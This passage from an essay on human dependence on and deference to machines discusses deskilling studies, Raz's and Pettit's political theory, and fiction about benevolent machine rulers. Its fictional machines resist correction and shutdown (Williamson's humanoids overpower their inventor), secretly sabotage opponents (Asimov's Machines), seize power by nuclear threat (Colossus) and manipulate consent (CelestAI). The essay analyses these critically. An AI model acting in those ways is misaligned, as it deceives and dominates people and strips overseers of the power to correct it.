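Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), suggests that people return to their machines for a different reason, the satisfaction of repairing them. Engineers once recorded the hand movements of Rudy Hertz, a master machinist in the town of Ilium, and a tape of them now runs the lathes without him. Workers replaced this way still have houses and full kitchens, but most can only get jobs in the army or a public-works corps. They rise up and smash the machines. Before the fighting is over, a crowd gathers at the railway station around a broken vending machine for Orange-O, a soft drink that almost nobody in the country can stand. A man with a gift for machinery gets it working, and people cheer and queue for a cup. Others search the wreckage for parts.

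The repair goes well, which shows that the people of Ilium still have their skill. They would be no worse off without Orange-O, but they have missed being useful, and mending machines is the useful thing they know how to do. The leaders of the revolt watch with dismay because they can see the whole system coming back. Vonnegut's joke is a serious objection to the idea that dependence comes only from weakness or laziness, because energetic people who enjoy solving problems would rebuild the machines sooner than lazy ones.

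In *WALL-E* the passengers of the spaceship seem to have lost both the ability and the wish to do things for themselves, but both are easily revived. The captain's one remaining duty is to make the morning announcements, and when someone gives him a printed manual, he orders it to read itself aloud. Yet a plant from Earth makes him curious, and he stays up asking the ship's computer about soil, farming and dancing. After their screens go dark, two passengers notice the ship's swimming pool and then each other.

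*WALL-E* is the most hopeful of these works about people's ability to learn again. With the robots' help, the passengers dig wells, plant crops and fish during the closing credits. The film doesn't show the first winter, when these people, barely able to stand, would have had to live on what they could grow. In Forster's story, Kuno recovers some of his strength through many days of exercise, which everyone around him finds indecent. He walks up and down a railway platform and holds a pillow at arm's length until he is strong enough to climb out through an old shaft. He dies with the rest, but he has met people living on the surface and believes they will carry on without restarting the Machine. His mother thinks, as Vonnegut would have, that some fool will start it again tomorrow.

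### How a skill can disappear while the service works

Knowledge is easier to measure than courage or the wish to act, and Forster describes how a society can lose it without noticing. The Machine's designers left full directions, and their successors each mastered a part of them. The service kept improving, but the better people knew their own jobs, the less they understood their neighbours', until nobody in the world understood the whole Machine.

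The authorities also abolished respirators, without which nobody could visit the surface, and only a few lecturers complained. Then small faults appeared. Gasping sounds interrupted the music and the bathwater stank, and people protested at first but soon got used to it. When the beds failed to arrive, the committee in charge admitted that the Mending Apparatus, the machinery that repaired everything else, itself needed repair. Somebody finally asked the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France worked.

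An invented example shows how long the quiet period can last. Suppose 1,000 people know how to maintain an automated water system, and restarting it by hand after a complete failure would take 300 of them. The system runs so well that the company stops hiring. Each year 5 per cent of those who remain retire or leave.

| Years since the company stopped hiring | People who can still maintain the system |
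|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 599 |
| 20 | 358 |
| 23 | 307 |
| 24 | 292 |
| 40 | 129 |

The number falls below 300 in year 24. The water is as clean as it was the day before, the bills may even be lower, and a customer survey would show nothing unusual. But the company can no longer do without its machine, and it will find out only when the machine fails or someone orders a drill.

When about 300 skilled people were left, the company could have kept the number steady with 15 new recruits a year, enough to replace the 5 per cent it was losing annually. By year 40 it would have to train at least 171 people to get back to 300, and only 129 would be left to teach them.

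These numbers are arbitrary. If 10 per cent left each year, the company would pass the threshold in year 12. The example also treats skill as something people either have or lack. In reality, those who stay would lose skill without practice, so the company would pass the threshold sooner. Good manuals and simulators would delay it. Under any of these assumptions, an owner who watches only the quality of the service will see no warning.

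### What researchers have measured

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared only examinations that doctors carried out without the software, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

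The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is large for such a short time, but the study cannot show that the software caused it. It was observational and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the software. The centres also carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The researchers did not test whether the doctors returned to their earlier performance after a few weeks without the software.

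Most of Forster's characters, however, never learned how to do things in the first place, because they grew up with the Machine. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software developers, most of them fairly junior, to complete short programming tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the tasks without help.

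The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person would need to check an AI system's work. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily have been chance. People who asked it to explain ideas and then wrote the code themselves did much better on the quiz than those who let it do the whole job. The experiment was small and lasted little more than an hour, so it shows what people failed to learn in one session. A developer who uses the same library every day for a year might well catch up.

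The two studies give the stories moderate support on one point. Even when the work gets done, skilled people may get worse at a task soon after they begin to share it with a machine, and beginners may not learn how to do it. Neither study found anything close to dependence as defined here. The Polish doctors could still perform a colonoscopy without AI and still found most of what they had found before, and the developers without an assistant finished their tasks almost as fast as those with one. Neither study measured courage or the wish to act, which mattered more than skill to Campbell and, in a different way, to Vonnegut.

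## Rule by a wiser machine: the case for obeying and the replies

People can depend on a machine without respecting it. An office may be unable to pay its staff without an old payroll program that everyone there considers stupid. *Deference* means following a machine's instructions or accepting its claims without judging the matter oneself, because one thinks it knows better. A taxi driver who knows the city well may defer to her satnav without depending on it, since she could ignore it tomorrow and find her own way. After ten years of following it, though, she may have forgotten the streets and come to depend on it.

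Deference also differs from giving in. Someone who obeys a computer only because it controls the missiles is giving in. *Paternalism* means overriding a person's choice for that person's own benefit. A benevolent machine ruler would not need paternalism if everyone deferred to it, but in these stories somebody usually refuses.

The case for obeying such a ruler has three premises and a conclusion:

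1. The machine knows better than people do what is good for them.
2. They will fare better if they obey it than if they decide for themselves.
3. They lose nothing by obeying that matters more than what they gain.
4. So they should obey it.

Plato argued in much this way for rule by philosophers. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its most careful modern form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he was thinking of governments. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would act better on the reasons B already has by following A's orders than by deciding alone. For example, a patient who wants to recover already has reason to take the right dose, and following her doctor's orders helps her do that without giving her a new goal.

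Raz also thought that an order from a real authority should replace one's own weighing of the matter. Suppose a machine decides correctly in 95 cases out of 100, and Anna, on her own, would decide correctly in 70. If she obeys only when she agrees, she does what she would have done anyway and gets 70 right. To get 95 right, she has to obey even when the machine seems wrong to her. She can beat 95 only if she can recognise some of its mistakes.

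Under the thesis, human rulers have quite limited authority. Raz pointed out that a government may have authority over most people about the safety of drugs, but not over an expert pharmacologist, who knows more than the officials. A superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist too, so this limit would exempt hardly anyone from its authority.

The argument then depends mostly on Raz's other condition, that authority does not extend to matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Marriage is an obvious candidate. Even if a machine could predict divorces extremely well, many people would still want to choose their own husband or wife, at a higher risk of choosing badly. Raz gave no list of such matters, so two people could accept his whole theory and still disagree about nearly everything a machine should be allowed to decide.

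In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not give someone authority over others. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A cardiologist at a dinner party may know that another guest should eat less salt, but that does not give her the right to take away his plate.

### When "good" means "safe"

Jack Williamson attacked the first premise in "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947. Underhill sells clumsy household robots, called androids, in a small town. Then a competitor opens a showroom. Its humanoids are small, black and graceful, and a single great brain on the planet Wing IV controls them all. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm."

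The humanoids offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. Most people are delighted. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns by telephone because his new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, and a humanoid replies that the directive makes this impossible. He never signs but loses the business anyway, in a court where all the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants.

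The directive gives three commands without ranking them. Since almost everything people do carries some risk, the command to guard them soon overrides the other two. The humanoids clear out Underhill's workshop and take away his son's darts and his wife's archery set. When he sarcastically asks for wooden blocks, they tell him that wood is hard and may splinter, and offer him plastic ones. He cannot work the taps in his own bathroom, because somebody might use them to drown himself.

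Ranking the directive's commands would not have helped. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the directive makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are ranked. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and the second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the first. A robot that interpreted "harm" as broadly as the humanoids do could follow Asimov's laws and still confiscate the darts.

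Silverberg (1968) reprinted the story in *Men and Machines*, an anthology he introduced by asking whether human life loses something essential when it becomes too easy. In the story, Sledge, a sick old lodger in the flat above Underhill's garage, answers that question. He turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to a war that destroyed most of the life on Wing IV. He no longer trusted human beings, so he built machines to save them from themselves, and he designed the central brain to resist any attempt to change the directive.

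Years later, a man fought his way across the mountains to Sledge's office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away for brain surgery. When Sledge next saw him, the man lay grinning in bed and said he liked the humanoids because they made men happy. Sledge learned that many other people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the directive. He toured the planet and found a population with nothing to do. The humanoids forbade science because laboratories are dangerous, rationed alcohol and supervised sex.

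So Sledge tried to rewrite the directive. He had built in a rule that no humanoid could touch him unless he asked, but when he reached for the crucial relays, the humanoids ignored the rule and put him on a ship. He went back three times with weapons and failed each time. As a last hope, he builds a device to destroy Wing IV from 109 light-years away. He works in his flat, which the humanoids may not enter uninvited. The device fails too, and the humanoids operate on him. He wakes cheerful and convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill, who has been helping him, hurriedly assures the nearest humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

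After that, asking people how they are no longer shows whether they are doing well, because the contented ones may have had the operation and the others have good reason to lie. The humanoids can therefore claim to have eliminated unhappiness on many planets, and nobody could refute them with a survey.

A defender of machine rule could say that Williamson has described a badly programmed machine, and that a wiser one would know there is more to life than safety. That is fair, but Sledge was brilliant and meant well, and he still discovered his mistake only by seeing the results, after he had made the directive impossible to correct. The story is a better argument against permanently fixing any definition of the good than against letting a machine act on one.

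The argument also rests on Sledge's opinion that futility is worse than war and death, which is an odd view for a man whose work killed most of a planet's people. Underhill's wife, Aurora, might disagree. She doesn't seem to miss making beds and scrubbing floors for lodgers, as she did before the humanoids came.

### When the machine is right

Isaac Asimov made the argument harder to resist in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) by granting the first two premises. In 2052, four computers called the Machines advise the world's four regions on production and employment. War and hunger have ended, but small problems have begun to appear, such as a steel company making too much steel and a canal in Mexico falling behind schedule.

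Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, finds that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He assumes that they have been trying to make the Machines look bad by disobeying instructions, and he proposes to suppress the Society. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that the Machines expect some managers to disobey and allow for it in their next calculation, so the Machines must be making the errors deliberately. Each error does just enough damage to cost an opponent an important post. The canal's engineer, for example, loses his position but can still earn a living.

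The Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole. They believe humanity needs them, so they protect themselves by weakening the people who might destroy them. They don't admit this, because the truth would hurt people's pride and might make them resist.

Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because people were always at the mercy of climate, economic forces and war. If she is right, the third premise holds, because people had no such say to lose.

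Her reply overlooks that the Machines, unlike the weather, respond to opposition. A farmer who digs a well during a drought does not risk losing his farm for it. The Machines treat any opposition as data and have already planned around it. People in 1950 may have had little control over the world economy, but nothing was systematically defeating their attempts to gain more.

The secrecy is a further objection, and it would remain even if every decision were correct. The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "Government House utilitarianism" for a system in which an enlightened few apply a moral theory that they hide from everyone else, as colonial officials might have done. Asimov's Machines govern this way. Byerley has not even been deferring to them, because he did not know their policy. Still, the Machines' opponents lose only their jobs, and in return nobody starves. A reader who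 shares Byerley's horror has to explain why a few engineers' careers, or the truth about them, should matter more than preventing starvation.

### The offer that Colossus makes

Near the end of the 1970 film, Colossus broadcasts its case for obedience. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) places the broadcast just as the plan to disarm the missiles reaches its climax. Colossus offers people "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death," as quoted in All The Tropes' *Colossus*.

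USC's *Colossus* rightly describes this as using nuclear weapons to force compliance. A threat gives people a reason to obey, but so does a robber's gun, and nobody thinks the robber has authority. University of Sydney's *colossus 1970* (2022) aptly links the choice between obeying and dying to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a promise made in fear of death is binding, and that a conqueror whom the defeated agree to obey is as lawful a ruler as any other. But he also held that subjects owe obedience only while the ruler can protect them, and that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed.

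The rest of the speech gives reasons, some of them fairly good. Colossus points out that its makers wanted it to prevent war, and that it has done so. Strange Horizons explains that this purpose leads to absolute power because people start wars, so a machine that must guarantee peace has to control people. Colossus then promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and admits to killing thousands to save millions later.

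Colossus next turns to the third premise. It says that people will complain of losing their freedom, but that freedom is an illusion and "all you lose is the emotion of pride." The film gives a reason to doubt this. Forbin, who designed Colossus, lives under constant observation after the takeover, and Colossus criticises the way he mixes a martini. To get any privacy, he has to pretend that a colleague is his mistress. When he says he needs her every night, Colossus asks how often he *requires* a woman, as opposed to wanting one, and they settle on four nights a week. Forbin loses his privacy and most of his ordinary choices as well as his pride, and other people in the film lose their lives.

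Colossus has a better argument when it says that being dominated by a machine is less bad than being dominated by other humans. A computer has no relatives to enrich and no taste for cruelty, and many people who lived under Stalin might have preferred one. But much of the terror ended when Stalin died in 1953, whereas Colossus will not die of old age and is already planning a larger successor.

Colossus also predicts that people will come to love it. Parents say something similar when they make a child practise the piano, and if the child is grateful as an adult, that is some evidence that the parents were right. But if Colossus controls what everyone learns, it can make people grateful whether or not its rule has been good.

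### A man frees humanity

Asimov (1975) returned to the question in *The Life and Times of Multivac*, a story for *The New York Times Magazine*. Catastrophes have killed nearly everyone, and the computers that saved the survivors have merged into one, Multivac. Five million people live long, comfortable lives and can spend them as they choose, unless Multivac thinks their choice reduces human happiness. It also judges anyone who breaks its rules. In the story, people can say whatever they like about Multivac, because talk is unimportant and Multivac punishes only acts.

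In Asimov's story, Ronald Bakst designs mathematical games. He used to belong to the Congress, a group of fourteen self-appointed opponents of the computer Multivac, but he recently gave evidence against a man who attacked one of its outlets. Noreen, who has lived with Bakst for five years, tells him that the Congress will put him on trial. When he reminds her that people now live long, safe and happy lives, she answers, "We live worthlessly now." She thinks people could run the farms and mines themselves, well enough at first and better with practice.

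Bakst has in fact been working to win Multivac's trust. He asks for help with an enormous problem about combinations of genes that might make it possible to breed a more contented humanity. Multivac believes that nothing could make people happier than accepting Multivac, so it devotes nearly all its effort to the problem. Bakst exploits this wish to do good. While Multivac is distracted, he goes to the one point in the network where a break will spread everywhere and disconnects a joint, and the humming stops.

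He tells the images of the fourteen that he has given them their freedom, and none of them speaks. *The Life and Times of Multivac*, as reprinted in Creative Computing (1976), ends with him asking, "Isn't that what you want?"

They may be silent because they are frightened, or because they are thinking about the farms and mines. Perhaps they enjoyed demanding freedom partly because they never expected to get it. Asimov leaves this open, and the answer affects the third premise a good deal. If people who have complained for years would not choose freedom when they could have it, perhaps they were not losing anything they valued more than comfort.

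Even so, they might be wrong about what they were losing. Raz's condition concerns what is more important to decide for oneself, and people can be mistaken about that. But it would be awkward for Bakst to argue this, because he is as paternalistic as Multivac and knows far less. He has made an irreversible decision for five million people, nearly all of whom he never consulted, because he believes it will be good for them.

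### How to check an adviser who knows more

The three premises don't address how people could know that the machine is wiser and means well. In a 2006 article, Raz added that subjects must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, since otherwise they would obey the right ruler only by luck.

The same problem arises with human experts. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), used the example of an eclipse. Most people cannot follow an astronomer's calculations, but they can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. If she is right about ten eclipses, they have good reason to believe her about the eleventh.

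Some advice is even easier to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but if a machine answers 89 and 97, anyone can confirm it in a minute. A superintelligence might solve much harder problems whose answers people could still check. If it designed a bridge, for example, engineers could load the bridge with sandbags before anyone drove across it.

Ruling a country offers few such tests. If a machine raises taxes now to prevent a depression in thirty years, and no depression comes, the machine may have prevented it or there may never have been one coming. A good record on small matters, such as predicting eclipses, helps only if the machine behaves the same way on large ones, and a machine that wanted power would have every reason to get the small matters right first to gain trust.

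Asking a second machine to check the first, as patients ask a second doctor, works if the two can disagree and neither gains by hiding the other's mistakes. In *Colossus*, the American and Soviet computers are built by enemies and so ought to be independent, but they join forces within days.

In "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley asks the Machines about the errors, and they answer that the matter admits of no explanation. Engineers cannot check their reasoning, because people designed only the first in a series of computers. Each computer helped to design a more complicated one, and the Machines came ten steps later. Calvin works out what they are doing from the pattern of who has lost his job. It is somewhat encouraging that she finds the truth without understanding their calculations. But she learns it after the opponents have gone, and the Machines may have let her see only what they could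 safely reveal.

### Consent that a machine could always get

A cautious designer might forbid the machine to do anything important to people without their consent. In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a long work of fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* by an author who writes as Iceman, a machine called CelestAI runs an online game. Its purpose is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies." It concludes that the best way to do this is to copy their minds into the game, which destroys their brains, but its programmer has forbidden it to do so unless they agree.

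So CelestAI persuades them, using its intimate knowledge of each player to choose the argument, the moment and the friend most likely to succeed. As more people leave, the economy outside collapses, and those who remain have less reason to stay. Almost everyone eventually agrees to go. The inhabitants describe life in the game as wonderful, and readers have disagreed about whether the story is a utopia or a horror story.

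People normally treat consent as invalid if someone obtained it by lies or threats, or if the person giving it was too drunk or too young to understand. A machine that understood people well enough could avoid all of these and still get their consent by choosing which true things to mention. This seems wrong because the machine would have got their consent whatever the facts were.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a good salesman persuades 80 per cent of the customers whom his product would suit and 20 per cent of those whom it wouldn't. If a customer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the product suits him, being persuaded should raise his confidence to 80 per cent. Now suppose a machine persuades 99 per cent of the first group and 98 per cent of the second. Being persuaded by the machine should raise the same customer's confidence to only slightly more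 than 50 per cent. His consent is sincere, but it is almost no evidence that the choice is good for him.

People could still validly agree to some things a superintelligence proposed. If it recommended a vaccine, they could check the results of a trial run by somebody else, which would not depend on how persuasive the machine was. It would also help if they could try the proposal for a year and then change their minds. CelestAI's offer fails on both counts, because the only witnesses are inside the game it controls, and nobody can come back.

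### Doctors, courts and central banks

The best reply for defenders of benevolent machine rule is that people already defer to experts and institutions. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they cannot explain. A company that thinks the judge has made a mistake still pays the damages. A central bank can raise the cost of millions of mortgages at a single meeting without asking voters. Hardly anyone calls this slavery. If it is reasonable to defer to people who know somewhat more, it seems strange to refuse to defer to a machine that knows far more.

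Critics' usual reply that people can dismiss their experts is too simple, especially for central banks, because governments deliberately made many of them independent. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and leave the inflation to the next government, so it does better to give up control of the decision. An adviser whom people can overrule whenever they dislike the advice may be of little use to them, which was also Anna's problem when she obeyed the machine only if she agreed with it.

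But a government can still take back powers that it has put out of easy reach. In Britain, the government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and a 1998 act lets it take over decisions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. Parliament could also repeal the act. Overriding the Bank is slow and embarrassing enough to discourage a minister before an election, but it remains possible if the Bank goes badly wrong.

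Medicine supports the defenders' case less than it first appears to. Doctors know far more than they did a century ago, but in many countries patients have more say than they did then, not less, as they would if authority grew with knowledge. In England, a mentally competent adult can refuse an operation that would save her life, even for a foolish reason and even if the surgeon is certain she is making a mistake. The law treats decisions about her body roughly as Raz treats matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly.

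Courts publish their reasons, and a losing party can usually appeal to a higher court. Judges are subject to the laws they apply, and they rely on doctors, whom a patient can sue before another judge. Each expert has power over one part of life and is an ordinary person in the rest. In Asimov's 1975 story, by contrast, Multivac grants work permits, tries offenders and decides what counts as happiness, so anyone with a complaint about these has to take it to Multivac.

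A defender could accept these objections and propose a machine with a narrow task, published reasons and a fixed term, after which people would vote on whether to keep it. Most of the objections in this section would then be much weaker, although the problem of persuasion would return at every vote. It would be difficult to hold the machine to those limits. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" also began with a narrow task, giving advice about production that managers were free to ignore. They went on to act against managers who ignored it, though nobody had asked them to.

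## Autonomy: what exactly the stories defend

Even a reader who accepted the whole case for obeying a wise machine might feel that the people under it had lost something. Characters in the stories usually call it freedom. *Autonomy*, or directing one's own life, is the broader word, and it covers at least five things:

- Options: a person has a decent range of worthwhile things to choose from. In a village where the mine is the only employer, most people are short of them.
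- Unmanipulated choice: nobody steers her by deceiving her or playing on her weaknesses.
- Non-domination: nobody has the power to interfere in her choices whenever they like, even if they never use it.
- Achievement: she brings about some of what happens in her life by her own effort. A marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish has arrived but has achieved nothing.
- Contact with reality: her life is more or less what she believes it to be. A man whose friends all secretly take money to like him has lost this, however good the company.

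Philosophers often treat achievement and contact with reality as goods separate from autonomy. This list includes them because characters who demand their freedom back are often asking for one of them.

### Options, and who controls the choice

Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority came up in the case for obedience, described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) sets out Raz's three conditions for such a life: the mental ability to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

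Raz used two imagined people to explain what makes a range of options "adequate". The Man in the Pit has enough food and can decide when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear, but he can decide nothing else. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a wild animal that hunts her. All her decisions matter enormously, but she can think only about staying alive. An adequate range therefore includes both trivial choices and choices with lasting effects, such as a career, and it leaves people free to think about something other than survival.

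Manipulation can damage autonomy without removing any options. The players in "Friendship is Optimal" could always have refused CelestAI's offer, but CelestAI was directing their choice.

Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that more options are not always better, because some tempt people away from the lives they want to lead, as the sirens' song tempted sailors. A compulsive gambler may have more control over his life in a town with no casino. Wall also imagines someone who gets everything she would have chosen but has no control over whether she gets it. He thinks her life lacks something, even though she is satisfied with it. Benevolent fictional machine rulers usually offer their subjects the same position, and most seem glad to have it.

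### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has led the revival of the idea of non-domination, which he traces to ancient Rome. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, a conversation with Mounk, he describes a slave who does almost anything he likes because his master is gentle, generous and easily outwitted. The Romans still considered this slave unfree, because he could do as he liked only as long as his master allowed it.

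The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* takes the example further. Suppose the slave learns to read his master's moods, so the master leaves him alone more and more. His life improves, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming free. A law that limited what masters could do would make him freer, even if his own master never noticed it. On this view, people who want freedom should try to reduce the master's power rather than make him kinder.

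In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering in a choice as removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates another person's choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if they aren't protected against every petty interference.

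Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination just means being safe from interference. Pettit and his allies can easily answer this for human masters, since a kind master may lose his temper, or die and leave the slave to a cruel heir. A machine might never lose its temper or die. If engineers could prove that its goodwill would last forever, defenders of non-domination would have to say that living by another's permission is bad in itself. Some people find this obvious, while others see no reason to believe it. But nobody in these stories has such a proof, and the makers of Williamson's humanoids and Jones's Colossus were confident without one.

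Pettit also requires the dominating party to be an agent that knows about its power. Forster's Machine seems to have no desires, so it probably doesn't dominate anyone, though the committee that runs it might. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in the paper, thinks the more serious wrong is for one natural person to rank below another. A computer is not a natural person, so it could not make anyone inferior in that way. Kolodny admits that being subject to an alien power may be bad too, but his view gives some support to Colossus's claim that a machine is a less humiliating master than a man.

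### Iain M. Banks's Culture

In Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, the Culture is about as kind a master as anyone could ask for. Its roughly 30 trillion people, spread across the galaxy, live for 350 to 400 years, never need to work, can change sex by wishing for it, and produce drugs in their own glands. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and most of the worlds. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale, and is explicit that the Minds govern.

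The protagonist of Banks's first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), opposes this arrangement. Horza, a shape-changing spy, fights for the Idirans, a species of religious conquerors, though he doesn't share their faith. He tells Balveda, a Culture agent, that the Idirans are at least on the side of ordinary biological life. He says her people are ruled by their machines and have become an evolutionary dead end.

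Horza chose a poor alternative to the Culture, because the Idirans rule the peoples they conquer much more harshly and give them fewer options. That doesn't make him wrong about the Culture. Banks has him die for the side that loses the war, and the Mind he was hunting later takes his name, either as a tribute or as a joke typical of the Culture.

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) defends his fictional society by insisting that nothing in it is compulsory. The Culture has no laws, only manners, and people who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. Individuals may leave the Culture. When it went to war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority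 declared itself neutral and left.

Banks also acknowledges the limits. A machine usually carries out what people have voted for. Aboard a starship, humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and he says only that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen to their guests' suggestions. Anyone who leaves the Culture loses its technology. Contact, the Culture's diplomatic service, also keeps the right to interfere with them.

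His defence is strongest on options and weaker on manipulation, partly because of his own fiction. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture wants a champion game player named Gurgeh to compete in a distant empire, so one of its drones tempts him into cheating and then blackmails him. He never learns that the Culture arranged it.

Non-domination is the hardest to judge. Any Mind could ignore a vote. But Pettit accepts that social pressure and the fear of ostracism can sometimes restrain the powerful as effectively as a law, and the Minds do restrain one another. In *Excession* (1996), other ships shun and insult a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. So a single Mind may not dominate anyone. But only the other Minds are strong enough to check it, and if they all changed their opinion of human privacy, humans could do little except complain. The Minds as a group therefore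 seem to dominate the humans, however well they behave. Horza was right about that, and Banks's list of what people are free to do doesn't really answer him.

Banks worried more about achievement. He wrote that people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's citizens need Contact's good works among less fortunate peoples to feel "vicariously useful". In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer named Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony that sounds like his, and learns that it could. When he asks why he should bother composing, the Mind compares him to climbers who struggle up a mountain for days and find picnickers at the top who flew there. The climbers may be annoyed, but they came because they wanted to climb.

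This answer works well for composers and climbers, who value the activity partly for its own sake. It helps a surgeon much less, because although she can still operate beautifully in the Culture, no patient's survival will ever depend on her.

### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

Roger Williams took the same worry further in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel he wrote in 1994 and published online eight years later (Williams, 2002). A programmer named Lawrence builds a computer that must obey Asimov's laws of robotics, and it learns to control matter. To keep everyone from harm, it moves humanity into an artificial world called Cyberspace, where nobody can die and people can have whatever they ask for. The TV Tropes page on the novel lists what this future has got rid of, from war to shame, and ends the list with "nothing to do".

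Caroline was very old and dying of cancer when the computer Prime Intellect cured her, and she has never forgiven it. She becomes a celebrity by having herself killed in inventive and revolting ways, and the computer brings her back each time.

Caroline has more options than anyone in history, but by Raz's standard she resembles the Man in the Pit, because nothing she chooses has lasting effects. She could have any house she builds just by asking, and she can get it back if she ruins it. Even murder is only a temporary inconvenience. Her deaths look like an attempt to find one act that Prime Intellect cannot make trivial, but she never finds one.

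She also cannot die for good. Asimov's laws rank preventing harm above obedience, so even Lawrence cannot make the computer stop. Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, calls this a "Second Law lock-out" and remarks that Lawrence worked without knowing about later ideas for preventing it.

In the end, Caroline and Lawrence argue the machine into collapse and wake up naked on a wild Earth. They find food, build shelter and raise children, and a broken leg is once again a disaster. Caroline can achieve things again, but she and Lawrence never consulted the billions of people who liked Cyberspace. Williams seems to have had doubts about the ending. *So what happend to the Transmigration?* outlines a sequel in which everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, and Williams counts the couple's attempt as a failure.

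### Cypher's steak and Nozick's tank

*The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, is the best-known story about contact with reality. Machines keep humans in pods and feed them a simulation of the late twentieth century. Morpheus, the leader of a small band of rebels, offers a programmer named Neo a blue pill that will let him forget the offer and a red pill that will show him the truth, and Neo takes the red one.

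In *The Matrix*, Cypher took the red pill nine years earlier and regrets it. Over dinner in the simulation, he admires a steak that he knows doesn't exist, and agrees to betray Morpheus if the machines will return him to the simulation as someone rich and important, with no memory of the real world. He then kills several of his crewmates. The murders make him easy to condemn, and viewers who hate him for them never have to decide whether he was wrong to prefer the simulation.

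Philosophers had been arguing about a similar choice for 25 years. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone could believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while inside she would not know she was in the machine. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside and look after them.

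Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. People want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind or anything else. And the tank would confine them to a world that other people had made, with no contact with any deeper reality. If he was right, people care about more than how life feels from the inside.

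He then added a "result machine", which would produce in the real world whatever result a person wanted. The result would not come from the person's own effort, and Nozick thought people would object to that as well. This machine is close to what Prime Intellect offers.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a revisionist trend that has weakened philosophers' confidence in the experience machine argument. People who refuse the machine stay in touch with reality, but they also keep the life they already have. To separate these two effects, Felipe de Brigard (2010) reversed the scenario in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that a stranger called Mr Smith, like the chief villain of *The Matrix*, rings the bell on a Saturday morning and tells them they have been in an experience machine all their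 lives, by mistake. They can go back to reality or stay and forget the conversation.

The students received one of three descriptions of their real lives:

| What the students heard about their real life | Would leave the machine | Would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

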